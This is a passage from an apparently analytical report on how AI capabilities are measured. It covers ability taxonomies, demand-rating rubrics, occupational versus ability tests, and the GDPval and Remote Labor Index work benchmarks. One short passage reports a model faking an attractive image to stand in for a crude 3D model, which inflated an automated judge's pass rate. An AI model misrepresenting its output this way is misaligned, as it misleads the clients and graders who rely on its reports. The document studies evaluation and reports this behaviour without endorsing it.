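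The code also commits companies to elicitation strong enough to reduce the risk of underestimating a model, and to match the elicitation that people who might misuse it could realistically achieve. The Act has no comparable wording, which could matter when a company disputes a model's classification. A company whose model exceeds the computing threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If its evidence is that the model failed a set of tests, regulators need to know how hard the company tried to make it pass.

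## Choosing which abilities to measure in a machine

A regulator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack can test it on that attack. But someone measuring a model's abilities must first decide which abilities there are, and researchers disagree about where the list should come from. Some take it from human psychology. Others try to write one that would suit any kind of mind, then check whether it predicts what machines get right.

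### Borrowing the list from people

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and count for 10 percent each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 just under 60 percent.

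Adding up the category scores lets a high score in one category fully make up for a low score in another. A system with perfect scores in nine categories but no way to store new memories, and so no way to carry over what it learned from one day to the next, would score 90 percent overall. A system that scored 90 percent in all ten categories would get the same total.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not adding scores together. Ryan Burnell also led the 2023 factor analysis described earlier. The framework, from Google DeepMind, has ten "faculties" and no weights. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine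 the basic ones.

To apply the framework, a tester gives the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The resulting profile gives the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an outside party should audit them. The profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build such tests.

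Percentiles are easy to interpret one at a time but harder to interpret together. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately. But few people are above the median on all ten. Only one person in 1,024 would be if the faculties were independent, and about one in 11 would be if every pair correlated at 0.5, which is roughly what human tests show. A system that did this would be more evenly competent than most people. Percentiles also cannot distinguish between two systems that both beat everyone in the sample, even if one is far better.

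Some of the ten faculties combine things this report keeps apart. Memory includes facts as well as the action patterns behind skills, so it covers both knowing that 7 + 8 is 15 and knowing how to carry a digit. The definition of reasoning is awkward because Burnell and colleagues aim to classify what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, yet would not normally count "automatic pattern matching" as reasoning. A tester who looks only at accomplishments can't tell whether a system used pattern matching.

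### A list for any kind of mind

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed a list of 14 abilities in *AI Extenders* (2019), drawing on human testing, research on animal cognition and the tasks that AI researchers work on. The abilities range from navigation and planning to communication and modelling other minds. Two abilities count as separate if a system could master one and fail at the other. Quantitative reasoning is separate from comprehension, for example, because a pocket calculator is excellent with quantities but cannot understand language.

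Human data can't supply such a rule, because it shows only which abilities happen to go together in people. It also tends to leave out anything that nearly every adult can do, such as keeping track of an object that has moved out of sight, because these abilities vary too little to produce a factor. A machine might fail at those things. Burnell and colleagues partly avoid the problem by also drawing on experimental psychology and neuroscience, and they include abilities as basic as detecting edges and judging distance.

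The rule has its own weakness, because it could keep dividing abilities forever. An engineer could build a machine that adds even numbers but not odd ones, yet nobody would want to count adding even numbers and adding odd numbers as separate abilities. Whoever writes the list still has to judge how broad an ability should be.

### Rating what each item demands

Zhou and colleagues turned part of this list into a measuring instrument. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They dropped the broad abilities that make little sense for a text model, such as hearing, and split some of the remaining seven to get eleven. They also added five areas of knowledge and three "extraneous" dimensions, which make an item harder or easier without changing the thinking it requires.

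| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences; formal sciences; everyday life |
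| Extraneous | Atypicality; volume; unguessability |

Atypicality is how unlikely an item is to have appeared on the internet or in a textbook, and its purpose is to catch contamination. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so it is higher when a tester sets ten sums as one item, as in the earlier example. Unguessability is the chance that a guess fails. For 47 + 38, it is nearly 100 percent as an open question and 75 percent when there are four options to choose from.

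Every dimension except unguessability has a written rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, and three sample items for each level. The scale is logarithmic. Zhou and colleagues explain in the supplement to the *Nature* version that an item is at level L if a random group of 10ᴸ people would have a better than 95 percent chance of including someone who gets it right. So about a quarter of people could correctly answer an item at level 1, about 3 percent at level 2, and about three in 100,000 at level 5.

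The rubrics don't always seem to match this definition. The preprint suggests that the Sally-Anne test might be at level 4 for modelling other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to work out where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds pass, but only about three people in 10,000 should pass a level 4 test.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items on 18 scales because the work would have taken people far too long. The items covered 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks and required 289,944 ratings. As a check, five people rated a sample of the items and then discussed their differences until they agreed. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, the five averaged 0.83 with one another before the discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus.

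### From demands to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on a dimension as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To find that level, they plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling curve. Most items place demands on more than one dimension, so for level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, they use only items rated 3 for logic and no higher than 3 for anything else.

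Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, having answered 62 percent of the 3,785 relevant items correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the test's hardest items would lower that percentage to below 40, but the ability would stay at 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level, not the number of items there. The estimate also uses only this model's answers, whereas in ordinary item response theory, adding new models to the sample can change every model's score.

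The scores aren't fully independent. An item rated 4 for both logic and mathematical knowledge counts towards both curves, so a model that lacks only the knowledge will look weaker at logic too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that how often this happens depends on the benchmarks. Ability scores above 5 are even less certain, because the rubrics stop at 5+. The researchers extend the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and give that assumption half the total weight in the fit.

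Comparing a system's ability profile with an item's demands predicts whether the system will succeed on that item. In the paper's example, the system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the item requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, so the margins are 1, −2, 3 and 2. The system should fail because it is two levels short on the second ability.

How sure one should be depends on whether strength elsewhere can make up for the shortfall. It sometimes can. Someone who is bad at faces may still recognise a friend by voice. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple formula that converts each margin into a chance of success with the item response curve and a slope of 1, which here gives 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. It then combines these chances x₁ to xₙ into one:

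S = ((x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

A very negative r makes S close to the lowest of the chances, so one low chance is enough to make S low, and r = 1 gives the ordinary average. Of the three reported values, r = 0.25 ranked real items best. With that value, and without the formula's extra term for guessing, S is 0.57 in the example. Multiplying the four chances, as one would if the system had to meet every demand independently, gives 0.07. The paper's example therefore assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, while the formula that worked best largely allows it. This may be partly because the ratings overlap, so a shortfall on one scale usually comes with shortfalls on several others.

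### What twenty benchmarks turned out to measure

Researchers can use the ratings to check a benchmark before testing any model on it. A benchmark for logical reasoning should contain items at many levels of logical demand, or it won't separate strong models from weak ones. Its items should also require little besides logical reasoning.

Many of the 20 benchmarks failed one or both of these checks. One set of questions from a Chinese civil service examination is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but doing well on it also takes a fair amount of nearly every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason, which test reasoning about time, cover such a narrow range of demand that they can't show much improvement. Hardly any benchmark required spatial reasoning or an understanding of other people's minds.

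These mismatches help explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether models can reason. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, which helped produce the work, reports that the same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on another that demands more. It is more useful to ask how much reasoning a model can manage than whether it can reason, and a demand scale at least provides a unit for measuring that.

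### What size and step-by-step reasoning changed

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families. OpenAI's models ranged from the old Babbage-002, which got 10 percent of the items right, to o1, which got 84 percent. Meta's Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The third family consisted of small Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained on that reasoning model's output.

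Knowledge increased mainly with model size, and distillation into small models did not make up the difference. Training models to reason step by step mainly helped with logic, quantities, and learning and abstraction. It also helped them pick out relevant information and, more surprisingly, interpret what other people believe or want, though only about 300 items tested that last ability to any real degree.

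Models with similar average scores can have different strengths. Llama-3.1-405B got 68.3 percent of all the items right and the distilled model with 14 billion parameters got 69.8 percent, but very large ordinary models tended to do better on knowledge, and small reasoning models on logic and mathematics. A hospital that wants a model to recall drug interactions should probably not choose the same one as an engineering firm that wants a model to check calculations.

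The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the Llama and Qwen models differed in their training data as well as in size and reasoning. In each family, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on almost every dimension.

All 15 models date from early 2025 or before. Microsoft mentions that GPT-5 also improved on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but its summary includes no profile of the model. Profiles of current models would probably need harder items, because the best of the 15 still had a fair chance of success at level 5, the highest level in the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales so that others could add levels.

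### Predicting success on new tasks and benchmarks

If the dimensions describe something general, they should help to predict a model's results on kinds of problem it hasn't attempted. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict from an item's 19 ratings whether the model would get it right. They tested each program on new items from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of its training. As in the propensity study described earlier, they used a ranking score on which guessing gets 0.5.

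Two rival methods used no ratings. One represented each question by averaging standard numerical codes for its words. The other was a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained further to predict success from the question's text. On familiar tasks, the ratings scored 0.84, the word codes 0.81 and the language model 0.84. On new tasks, the scores were 0.81, 0.74 and 0.79. On new benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75, and both rivals dropped much further. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training the program that used them took four seconds on a laptop chip, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

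The program's estimates were also well calibrated, which means that when it gave items a 70 percent chance of a correct answer, about 70 percent of them were answered correctly. On familiar tasks, its estimates were off by about one percentage point on average, compared with three or four for the alternatives.

The *Nature* version reports almost the same results for the ratings as the preprint, and its supplement includes tests with fewer dimensions or other lists. The scores below are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

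| What the program was given | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 dimensions | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except the three extraneous ones | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most useful dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only the three extraneous dimensions | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
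| Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals, plus overall difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |

Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone provided about 70 percent of the full set's improvement over guessing on familiar tasks, and nearly 60 percent on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of what decides success on popular benchmarks has little to do with the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. If a tester can use a question's length, rarity and number of options to predict whether a model will miss it, a high score is weak evidence of reasoning.

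This conclusion is less certain because leaving out the three dimensions hardly lowered the scores. The other 16 dimensions must carry much of the same information. Hard problems tend to be long and unusual, so volume and atypicality may predict failure partly because they correlate with real demands. The data can't show how much each contributes to the predictions.

The row for overall difficulty is more troubling for the project. The researchers got this rating by asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was. On new benchmarks, where a general scale should be most valuable, that rating alone scored 0.699, and the full set of dimensions added less than 0.05. Zhou and colleagues expect the gap to widen with training data that covers more combinations of demands, which is plausible but untested. Developers also can't tell from a single difficulty rating whether a model failed for lack of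 logic or lack of chemistry.

Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the method's ranking score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. Its score on new tasks was 0.85. Neither score measures accuracy. GPT-4o got 71 percent of the items right, so a program that always predicted success would be 71 percent accurate but have a ranking score of only 0.5.

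### Whether human categories fit machines

All of these lists use words that people invented to describe one another, and those words may not be the right categories for machine behaviour. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of Zhou's co-authors, notes that systems that can do advanced mathematics may struggle with long games such as Pokémon, which seem easier to us. When Ilić and Gignac sorted benchmarks into four human abilities, as described earlier, the models' scores didn't group that way.

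Speed illustrates the difficulty. It is a broad ability in people, and Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of their total. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties, partly because of the hardware problem mentioned earlier, but still want testers to measure it. Zhou and colleagues think that processing speed is not very informative about AI systems, and neither is working memory, which makes up another tenth of Hendrycks's total. A list of human abilities can also omit one that a machine has. People read with their eyes or fingers, whereas a language model takes in text directly, so Burnell and colleagues had to add "text perception", a faculty that no human has in that form.

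They accept the general point. They expect that some human abilities will turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will develop abilities that aren't on the list. They defend the list because they want to know how machines compare with people. An employer who asks whether a system could replace a person needs a comparison in human terms, even if the system works in a completely different way.

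Zhou and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that an explanation has to make sense to the people who use it. Factor analysis could derive the categories from the machines' own results, but the factors would be hard to interpret and would change with the sample, as they did between Burnell's 2023 study and Ilić and Gignac's. Categories that change with each generation of models are no use for tracking progress across generations.

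Both replies are reasonable, but they show that human terms are useful for communication more than that they are accurate. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at items where one dimension was the main demand, higher demand went with more failures on 17 of the 18 scales, and the link was fairly clear on 14. The exception was spatial reasoning, where items that people would call harder were not harder for the models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable items. The shortage is real, but the same result would also be expected if the human category didn't apply to the models.

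One way to settle such disputes is to test which list best predicts models' results. Zhou and colleagues found that their dimensions predicted better than Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, and better than a list of six common uses of chatbots. They did not test the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities or Google DeepMind's faculties. Adding them would take fairly little work, since the items and the models' answers already exist and only new ratings are needed. If a list based only on human abilities predicted results on new benchmarks as well as one designed for any kind of mind, there would be little reason to prefer the second.

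### A language model as the rater

GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested. It might misjudge how hard a question is for the same reason that it gets the question wrong. It was also the most predictable of the 15 models, possibly because it had rated the items itself.

The supplement has good evidence against the second worry. When DeepSeek-V3 produced the ratings instead, the predictions were about as good, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. Even the small Llama-3.1-8B was a usable rater, with scores about 0.03 to 0.05 lower. The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o's ratings differed more from the human consensus on questions it got wrong. They found almost no relationship on average across the 18 scales (a correlation of −0.06). The correlations on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, which could be noise from small samples.

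These checks can't detect a mistake that all the raters make. The three language models learned from much of the same text, which includes people's opinions about what is difficult. If people and models both assume that a kind of question is easy when it is actually hard for machines, every rater will be wrong. But such a mistake would make predictions worse, so it should show up as items with low demand ratings that strong models keep failing. Collecting those items would be a good way to find gaps in the rubrics.

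Atypicality is the least trustworthy rating. It estimates how likely an item is to have appeared somewhere, but the rater can't see the training data of the model being tested. The rater can identify a textbook classic, but can't detect that a developer bought 10,000 similar questions last month.

### Prediction without a trait

A scale can predict well without identifying the trait responsible, just as height would predict vocabulary among schoolchildren of different ages. Microsoft refers to "18 core abilities", but Zhou and colleagues added two of them, volume and atypicality, because these aren't abilities in the ordinary sense. A model still gets a level on each of the two, by the same method as for logic.

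Some of the other scales may also be less distinct than their names suggest. The best single predictor was the demand for knowing what one knows, even though most of the items were ordinary questions with right answers. Raters may have treated it as another measure of general difficulty. Learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two other dimensions, and the program did almost as well on new benchmarks with only six dimensions as with all 19.

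Zhou and colleagues reply that two dimensions are distinct if one can write a question that is high on one and low on the other, even if benchmarks rarely contain such questions. This resembles Hernández-Orallo and Vold's rule, but it applies to questions rather than to the systems that answer them. The two rules can give different results. For example, it is easy to write a question that needs arithmetic and no geography, and another that needs the reverse, yet every model might improve at both together.

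This may not matter to someone deciding whether to use a model, as long as the predictions are good. But Zhou and colleagues also claim that their method gives causal explanations, so that one can say a system failed because its second ability was too low, and ask what would have happened if that ability had been higher. Correlations between ratings and results can't establish these causal claims.

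Testers could check whether an ability explains a model's failures by changing only the demand for that ability. For example, they could take a sum that the model gets right, such as 47 + 38, and put it in a story with more and more irrelevant numbers. The arithmetic would stay the same while the demand for identifying relevant information rose. The explanation would gain support if the model started to fail at about the level its profile gives for that ability, and a model with a higher level could handle more irrelevant numbers. Developers could also train a model to ignore irrelevant details in one kind of problem, then check whether it improves on other items with the same demand, and only on those.

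## Testing AI for work by ability or by task

An employer may not know whether a model can do the firm's bookkeeping, even if a tester can show which ability the model lacks. Ackerman and Hernández-Orallo give opposite advice about how to find out in their chapters of *AI and the Future of Skills* (2021), an OECD volume on comparing AI with human workers. Ackerman argues that AI should take the kinds of tests used to license people for an occupation. Hernández-Orallo argues that testers should measure abilities, because success at one task reveals little about success at another.

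### The case for occupational tests

Ackerman starts with the purpose of ability tests, which is to predict how well people will do. Alfred Binet designed his early intelligence tests to predict which children would fail at school, and psychologists have since used ability tests to predict who will do well in training or at work. A high score doesn't mean that someone can already do a job. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract visual puzzles, doesn't measure whether a person knows any plumbing, and neither does a broader intelligence test. During the First World War, psychologists wanted to find people who could work as cooks, mechanics or barbers without further training, so they developed trade tests, the most successful of which required people to demonstrate the work.

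Ackerman gives the example of a processor and a six-axis robot arm, which together have enormous potential to do human jobs but can't do any of them without software. He concludes that discussing a system's potential is practically useless for determining what it can do now, and probably not much better for predicting what it will do in the future.

The example supports a narrower conclusion. A robot arm without software would fail an ability test as well as a trade test, so it doesn't show that a system can have high measured ability without skill. Its potential is in its hardware, which no ability test measures. A trained language model is more like an arm whose software already accepts instructions in English. Users can set it a new task in a sentence, so its potential is much closer to what it can already do.

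Evidence from people is mixed. Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-estimated how well hiring tests predict job performance and found correlations of about 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for samples of the work itself, and 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability. Knowledge tests did best, as Ackerman would expect, but ability tests did almost as well as work samples. However, new employees usually get some training before anyone judges their performance, which gives ability time to affect the result, whereas Ackerman is asking what a system can do without that training.

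### The case for ability tests

Hernández-Orallo's main example is the 20-year gap between machines mastering chess and mastering Go. He adds that when he wrote, robots had been cleaning floors in homes for years, but none could properly clean a table full of objects.

Chess and Go are weaker evidence than they appear, because no single system mastered chess and then failed at Go. IBM built Deep Blue only for chess, and it couldn't play Go. The 20-year gap shows that researchers' progress on one task doesn't reliably predict their progress on another, but it doesn't show how well one task predicts another within a general-purpose system. Hernández-Orallo warns that when people say AI can do two things, they often mean that one system does the first and a different system does the second. The gap also closed once researchers had a general method. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess,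 Go and shogi with one algorithm, though with a separately trained network for each game.

Two benchmarks of paid digital work, both published in October 2025 and described below, provide a better example. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent against experienced professionals on GDPval but completed only 1.7 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The harnesses explain some of the difference, but it is still far larger than one would expect if success at one kind of office work carried over to others. So Hernández-Orallo's premise seems to hold for general-purpose models too.

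His conclusion also depends on the claim that work keeps changing. Where work stays the same, he accepts that it makes sense to test a standardised task such as driving.

Ackerman's plan relies on abilities more than he admits. He would list the jobs that require a test, ask experts to sort them by the abilities and skills they demand, group the similar ones, and test AI on a sample from each group. This is useful only if passing the exam for one job is evidence of how the AI would do in the other jobs in its group, which is a claim about ability, though limited to that group.

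*Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, Elliott's closing synthesis of the volume, recommends testing both separate abilities and complete tasks. A system can fail at a job because one of its abilities is too weak, or because it can't combine abilities that are each good enough. Tests of separate abilities can identify a weak ability, but only a complete task can reveal a failure to combine abilities.

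### Estimating a job's exposure from abilities

Economists were using abilities to link AI to jobs before language models could do much office work. In *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and asked crowd workers which of O*NET's 52 abilities each could be used for. They then calculated an exposure score for every occupation:

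exposure of a job = sum of (exposure of each ability × its weight in the job) ÷ sum of the weights

Each ability's weight combines O*NET's ratings of its importance to the job and the level the job requires. Suppose a bookkeeper needed only two abilities, working with numbers (exposure 0.7, weight 3) and finger dexterity (exposure 0.1, weight 1). The job's exposure would be (2.1 + 0.1) ÷ 4, or 0.55. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries were among the most exposed, and dancers were the least exposed.

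Nobody tested an AI system to produce these scores. They indicate where AI might be relevant, and Felten, Raj and Seamans stated that exposure could mean AI helping workers as well as replacing them. The weights also describe what the job requires of people, and a machine may do the work without meeting those requirements. Spreadsheets took over most of a bookkeeper's arithmetic decades ago without having any general ability with numbers, and firms kept employing bookkeepers.

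Songül Tolan and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, tried to connect jobs to AI research in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021) by linking 59 kinds of work task to the 14 abilities on Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. They measured how much attention each benchmark was getting, for example from the number of papers about it. They didn't use the benchmark scores because, as Hernández-Orallo explains in his OECD chapter, one can't average 90 percent on an image test with 570 points in Pac-Man, and the best scores on different benchmarks usually belong to different systems. Measuring attention can suggest which jobs AI research is heading towards, but not whether any system can do them.

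The OECD project eventually produced its own scales, the *AI Capability Indicators* (2025), released in beta. The nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulating objects, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, and the top one corresponds to full human performance. Experts used published evidence to place the state-of-the-art AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

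The indicators rate actual AI performance, and they cover physical work, which the benchmarks of paid work leave out. An employer or a ministry could compare the levels with what a job demands and see roughly which parts AI can't do. But five levels are too coarse to predict whether a system can process a particular firm's invoices. The published ratings are also about two years old, so they predate all of today's frontier models.

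### Using paid work as the test

A more direct way to find out whether AI can do a job is to give it some of the work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues did this for OpenAI in *GDPval* (2025), using tasks from occupations where most of the work is digital. One task is to prepare a spreadsheet quoting prices for medical equipment. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues used complete freelance projects instead, such as animations, floor plans and sound effects. Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026). The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen gives the Remote Labor Index leaderboard of 10 November in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

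| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with 220 used for the main results | 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work |
| Origin | Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work | Mostly freelancers' past projects |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation, comparing unlabelled results | Three evaluators per project, by majority vote |
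| Standard for success | At least as good as the professional's version | At least as good as the freelancer's version, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about 13 months, but not all of the rise came from better models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Their budget was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Claude Fable 5 then scored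 15.8 percent with a budget of $150 per project, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent with $50. The scores are therefore evidence of what a model, harness and budget can achieve together. That suits an employer who would be paying for all three, but it makes the models harder to compare.

The judges' reliability also needs checking. Mazeika and colleagues report that pairs of evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but they measured this when nearly every project was a clear failure. Two judges who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the work improved, so their figure is weak evidence that the judges are reliable when a system scores 41 percent. On GDPval, where AI and human work were closer in quality, human experts agreed 71 percent of the time.

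Grading became less accurate when an AI model replaced human judges. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge on earlier systems, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, which was actually crude and untextured, but a judge could only notice this by opening the 3D file.

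### What these scores predict about a job

A score on GDPval doesn't translate directly into time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional needs 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times as fast as a person. But if the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the 61 percent that fall short, the average task takes 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 355 minutes, plus the model's own time, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5 percent, the professional would have been faster working alone. The estimate understates the time saved in that people can often fix a poor draft without starting again. However, it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, and reviewers judged that about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing attempts would have been catastrophic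 if used.

GDPval also gives the model all the information it needs, although working out what to do is a large part of many jobs. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, which left the model to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem. Both benchmarks leave out teamwork and conversations with clients. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that takes months to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking.

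Brand and Burnham conclude that AI systems with high scores would change how people do digital jobs, but that the scores would not show that AI could take over whole jobs. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking them. A freelancer who sells logos or sound effects can read the Remote Labor Index fairly literally, because its projects are the kind of work they sell. The index is a much weaker guide for an employee whose work depends on colleagues and on knowledge of the firm.

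Another study of real work, this time by an employer, gives Ackerman some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for an employee. The index is the best available measure of general ability, but a top score on it did not mean that a model could do this employer's work.

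Even so, progress on tasks may be more general than chess and Go suggest. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI improves abruptly on narrow groups of tasks or gradually on most of them. It drew on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET, and found mainly gradual, broad improvement. Success at one text task may therefore be a reasonable sign that AI will come to succeed at others. The study left out work that isn't text, which makes up most of the Remote Labor Index.

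Mazeika and colleagues go further, arguing that an AI that could automate all current remote work, without being fitted to the test, would probably have general cognitive skills much like a person's and could take on new jobs as they arose. They therefore hope to draw a conclusion about ability from their task benchmark. Their argument depends on the AI not being fitted to the test. Although 230 of the benchmark's 240 projects are private, developers can still train models on similar ones, as they could with ARC-AGI.

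How long a job takes a person doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do it either. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and worse on longer ones, but in the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as human time rose. Models took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

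### Why a human licence may not certify a machine

Licensing exams are attractive because they already exist and the public trusts them. But as Elliott explains, every test covers only some of what a job requires, and testers assume that people who do well on that part can do the rest. That assumption comes from experience with people and may be wrong for AI.

Suppose a job requires two skills, and the exam tests only one because nearly every adult has the other. The licence is reliable if 98 percent of the people who pass have the untested skill, but if only half of the AI systems that pass the same exam have it, half of the systems it certifies can't do the job. Examiners could check whether people who pass can do the job by tracking their performance at work, but those results wouldn't apply to AI systems.

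One example of an untested skill, from Ackerman, is reading handwriting. People can learn to sort mail quickly because they already have this skill, but handwritten addresses were a serious problem for early AI. Ackerman also notes that there is no adequate list of the skills that nearly all adults share. Examiners therefore don't know which skills they have left out, and can't simply add them to the exam. New York's barber exam covers tasks such as combing the head and tapering the nape, but presumably doesn't need to test whether candidates can tell an ear from hair.

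OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of candidates. That same year, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm for submitting a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had used ChatGPT shortly before GPT-4's release, so the incident doesn't show what GPT-4 would have done. But bar examiners have little reason to test whether candidates cite nonexistent cases as real, since human lawyers rarely make this mistake.

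A system can also be built to pass a particular test. Hernández-Orallo recalls that once AI researchers had access to a kind of IQ problem, they needed less and less time to build a program that excelled at it, but the program could do nothing else. A person who crams for a plumbing exam, by contrast, can still use their hands and draw on years of ordinary experience.

The more of a job an exam includes, the fewer assumptions are needed to judge from the result whether a candidate can do that job. Elliott describes a German test for manufacturing technicians that lasts several hours, in which candidates build a working module from technical drawings and discuss it with examiners. Passing this test would be much stronger evidence that a machine could do the job than passing a written exam. If a machine can't build the module with the tools it would have at work, there is no need to speculate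 about its untested skills.

### Choosing tests for a bookkeeper's work

A small firm that receives 500 supplier invoices a month may want to know how much of its bookkeeper's job an AI system could do. Entering the invoices is a fixed, repeated duty, so the firm should test it directly. It can give the system invoices from last year for which it knows the correct entries, using the model, software and permissions it intends to use for the job. If an invoice lists items at $47 and $38, the system should record a total of $85. If the supplier has written the total as $75, the system should flag the mistake.

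If the system makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen invoices, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the system's error rate is below 1 percent, because a system with a rate of 1 percent or more would process all 300 correctly less than 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). An error rate of 1 percent would still mean five wrong entries a month. The firm would need about 3,000 invoices without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The bookkeeper's own error rate is a sensible standard for how low the system's rate should be.

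A random sample of invoices will contain few of the cases that matter most. Ackerman recommends the critical incident technique, which builds test items from situations that have had an outsized effect on success or failure. For this firm, those situations might include a duplicate invoice, a credit note that should be subtracted, and a fraudulent email announcing a supplier's new bank details. The firm should report the results on these items separately, because one payment to a fraudster could cost more than a year of small errors.

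A test of quantitative reasoning would add almost nothing, because the firm already has direct evidence on the duty it cares about. That evidence holds as long as the invoices, software and model stay the same. When one of them changes, the firm has to test the model on that duty again.

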